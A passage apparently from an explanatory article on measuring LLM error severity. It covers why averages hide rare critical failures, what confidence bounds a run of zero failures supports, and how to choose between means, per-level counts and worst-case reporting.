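log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with severity *m* or higher. If *b* is 1, errors of severity 3 or higher are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or higher. If *b* is smaller, the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises. Wang reports that when people did the scoring, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of *b*. When AI judges did the scoring, 31 pairs did.

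Comparing slopes between models can be misleading because Wang's method chooses a separate starting point on the severity scale for each model. In the results for all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's slope starts at 0.5 and Ministral-14B's at 2.5, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. These models are Wang's main example. DeepSeek's slope is 0.655 and Ministral's is 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are more often severe, but each model made about 17 errors of 3.0 or higher, and Ministral made more of 2.0 or higher.

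Wang calls the severity distributions of 17 of the models heavy-tailed. The term usually means that extreme cases are more common than an exponential curve would predict, but Wang applied it to any model that another curve fitted better than an exponential one. On an exponential curve, the number of errors falls by the same factor with each equal step up in severity. In the AI judges' scores for Ministral, the number falls faster near the top. About half of its errors at 1.5 or higher reach 2.0, but less than a quarter of those at 2.5 or higher reach 3.0, and none reaches 4.0. The study shows that models with similar error rates can differ in severity, but it doesn't show that extreme errors are unusually common.

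People may also be unable to use all nine levels reliably. In a pilot study, a human rater could reliably tell apart only six of them and used the half-steps less often. But when Wang merged the nine levels into seven or five, the new rankings of models by slope had correlations of only 0.43 and 0.16 with the original. The ranking therefore depends on distinctions that people may not be able to make.

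The AI judges were often too harsh as well. An expert checked 340 answers that they had scored 2.0 and thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. This share ranged from 15 to 55 percent depending on the model, so some of the differences between models may come from the judges.

### Why averages hide rare critical failures

Suppose a pharmacy asks two chatbots 1,000 questions each. The pharmacy gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

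| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 480 | 200 |
| Major errors | 30 | 20 |
| Critical errors | 0 | 3 |
| Average penalty per answer | 0.63 | 0.38 |

B has the better average, although it made three errors that could kill someone. Those errors added only 0.075 penalty points per answer, while making fewer minor errors than A lowered B's average by 0.28. A would have the better average only if the penalty for a critical error were more than 110 points.

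When the penalty for a critical error is very high, the score depends heavily on luck. If a chatbot makes a critical error once in 1,000 answers, a test of 300 answers has a 74 percent chance of containing none. At 1,000 points per critical error, these errors would usually add nothing to the test's average score, but sometimes they would add 3.3 points or more.

An average also depends on what the tester averages over. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that one system's translations in WMT's 2026 evaluation ranked 13th of 44 when every segment counted equally, and 20th when every document did. Each spoken-language document was a single segment, while a software document had up to 37. Counting by document gave more weight to the spoken material, which the system translated worst. Its median segment scored 85 out of 100, but 15 percent of its segments scored below 50.

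### What zero failures can prove

Reporting critical failures separately avoids the problem of averaging, but a count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that 300 trials without a failure still allow at 95 percent confidence, we set this probability to 5 percent:

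(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The model could therefore still fail critically about 1 percent of the time, or 10,000 times in a million answers. The limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers tested without a critical failure. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 such answers.

Even that limit holds only if the trials are independent, graders catch every failure, and the questions resemble what users will ask. If the 300 answers come from asking 30 questions ten times each, and the model either always fails on a question or never does, the test amounts to only 30 trials and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. If graders notice only 65 percent of critical failures, as the linguists did with each other's major translation errors, the limit for 300 independent trials rises to 1.5 percent.

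Comparing two models is difficult for the same reason. The pharmacy found no critical errors in 1,000 answers from A, but A's true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, the same as B's observed rate. With none for A, B would have needed at least six critical errors for a standard test (Fisher's exact test) to find a difference at the usual 5 percent level. B's three errors are a good reason to investigate it, but they don't prove that A is safer.

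*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a way to report this uncertainty for harmful conversations. Researchers link related prompts in a network, sample conversations that move through it, and have an AI judge label the responses. They calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response. With one way of choosing conversations, the lower bound for the model DeepSeek-R1 was over 70 percent for cybercrime. The bounds apply only to conversations chosen in that way, and they don't account for the judge's mistakes.

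### Mean, counts or worst case

The pharmacy could report its results in three ways, each of which suits a different decision.

| Report | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.63 | 0.38 | Whether a new version is better overall |
| Count per level (minor, major, critical) | 480, 30, 0 | 200, 20, 3 | Whether a product is safe enough to release |
| Worst case | A major error | A critical error | What to investigate first |

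A weighted mean uses every error, so it can detect a small improvement that would be hard to see in the critical errors alone. It works best for comparing versions of one product using the same questions, graders and penalties. A team that relies on it should still check that the improvement didn't come with new critical errors.

With separate counts, the pharmacy can set a limit for each severity level, as factory inspectors do for each class of defect, and readers who disagree with the penalties can apply their own. The report should also include the number of answers tested and an upper bound on the rate of critical failures, because a model that had none in the test could still have them in use.

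The worst case is useful because one example proves that a failure can happen. If B tells a customer to double a dose of blood thinner, its developers need to find out why, whatever its average score. But the worst case is a poor way to compare models, because more testing tends to uncover a worse one. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 answers, a tester has a 26 percent chance of finding it in 300 trials and a 95 percent chance in 3,000. So when two models are equally safe, the one tested more thoroughly can look more dangerous.

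None of these reports identifies which new answers somebody should check before using them, which requires estimating the risk of each output. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. AI judges rated the translations for risk without seeing a human version. Reviewing the 10 percent they rated riskiest would have caught 81.6 percent of the major errors, though AI models had also decided which errors were major.
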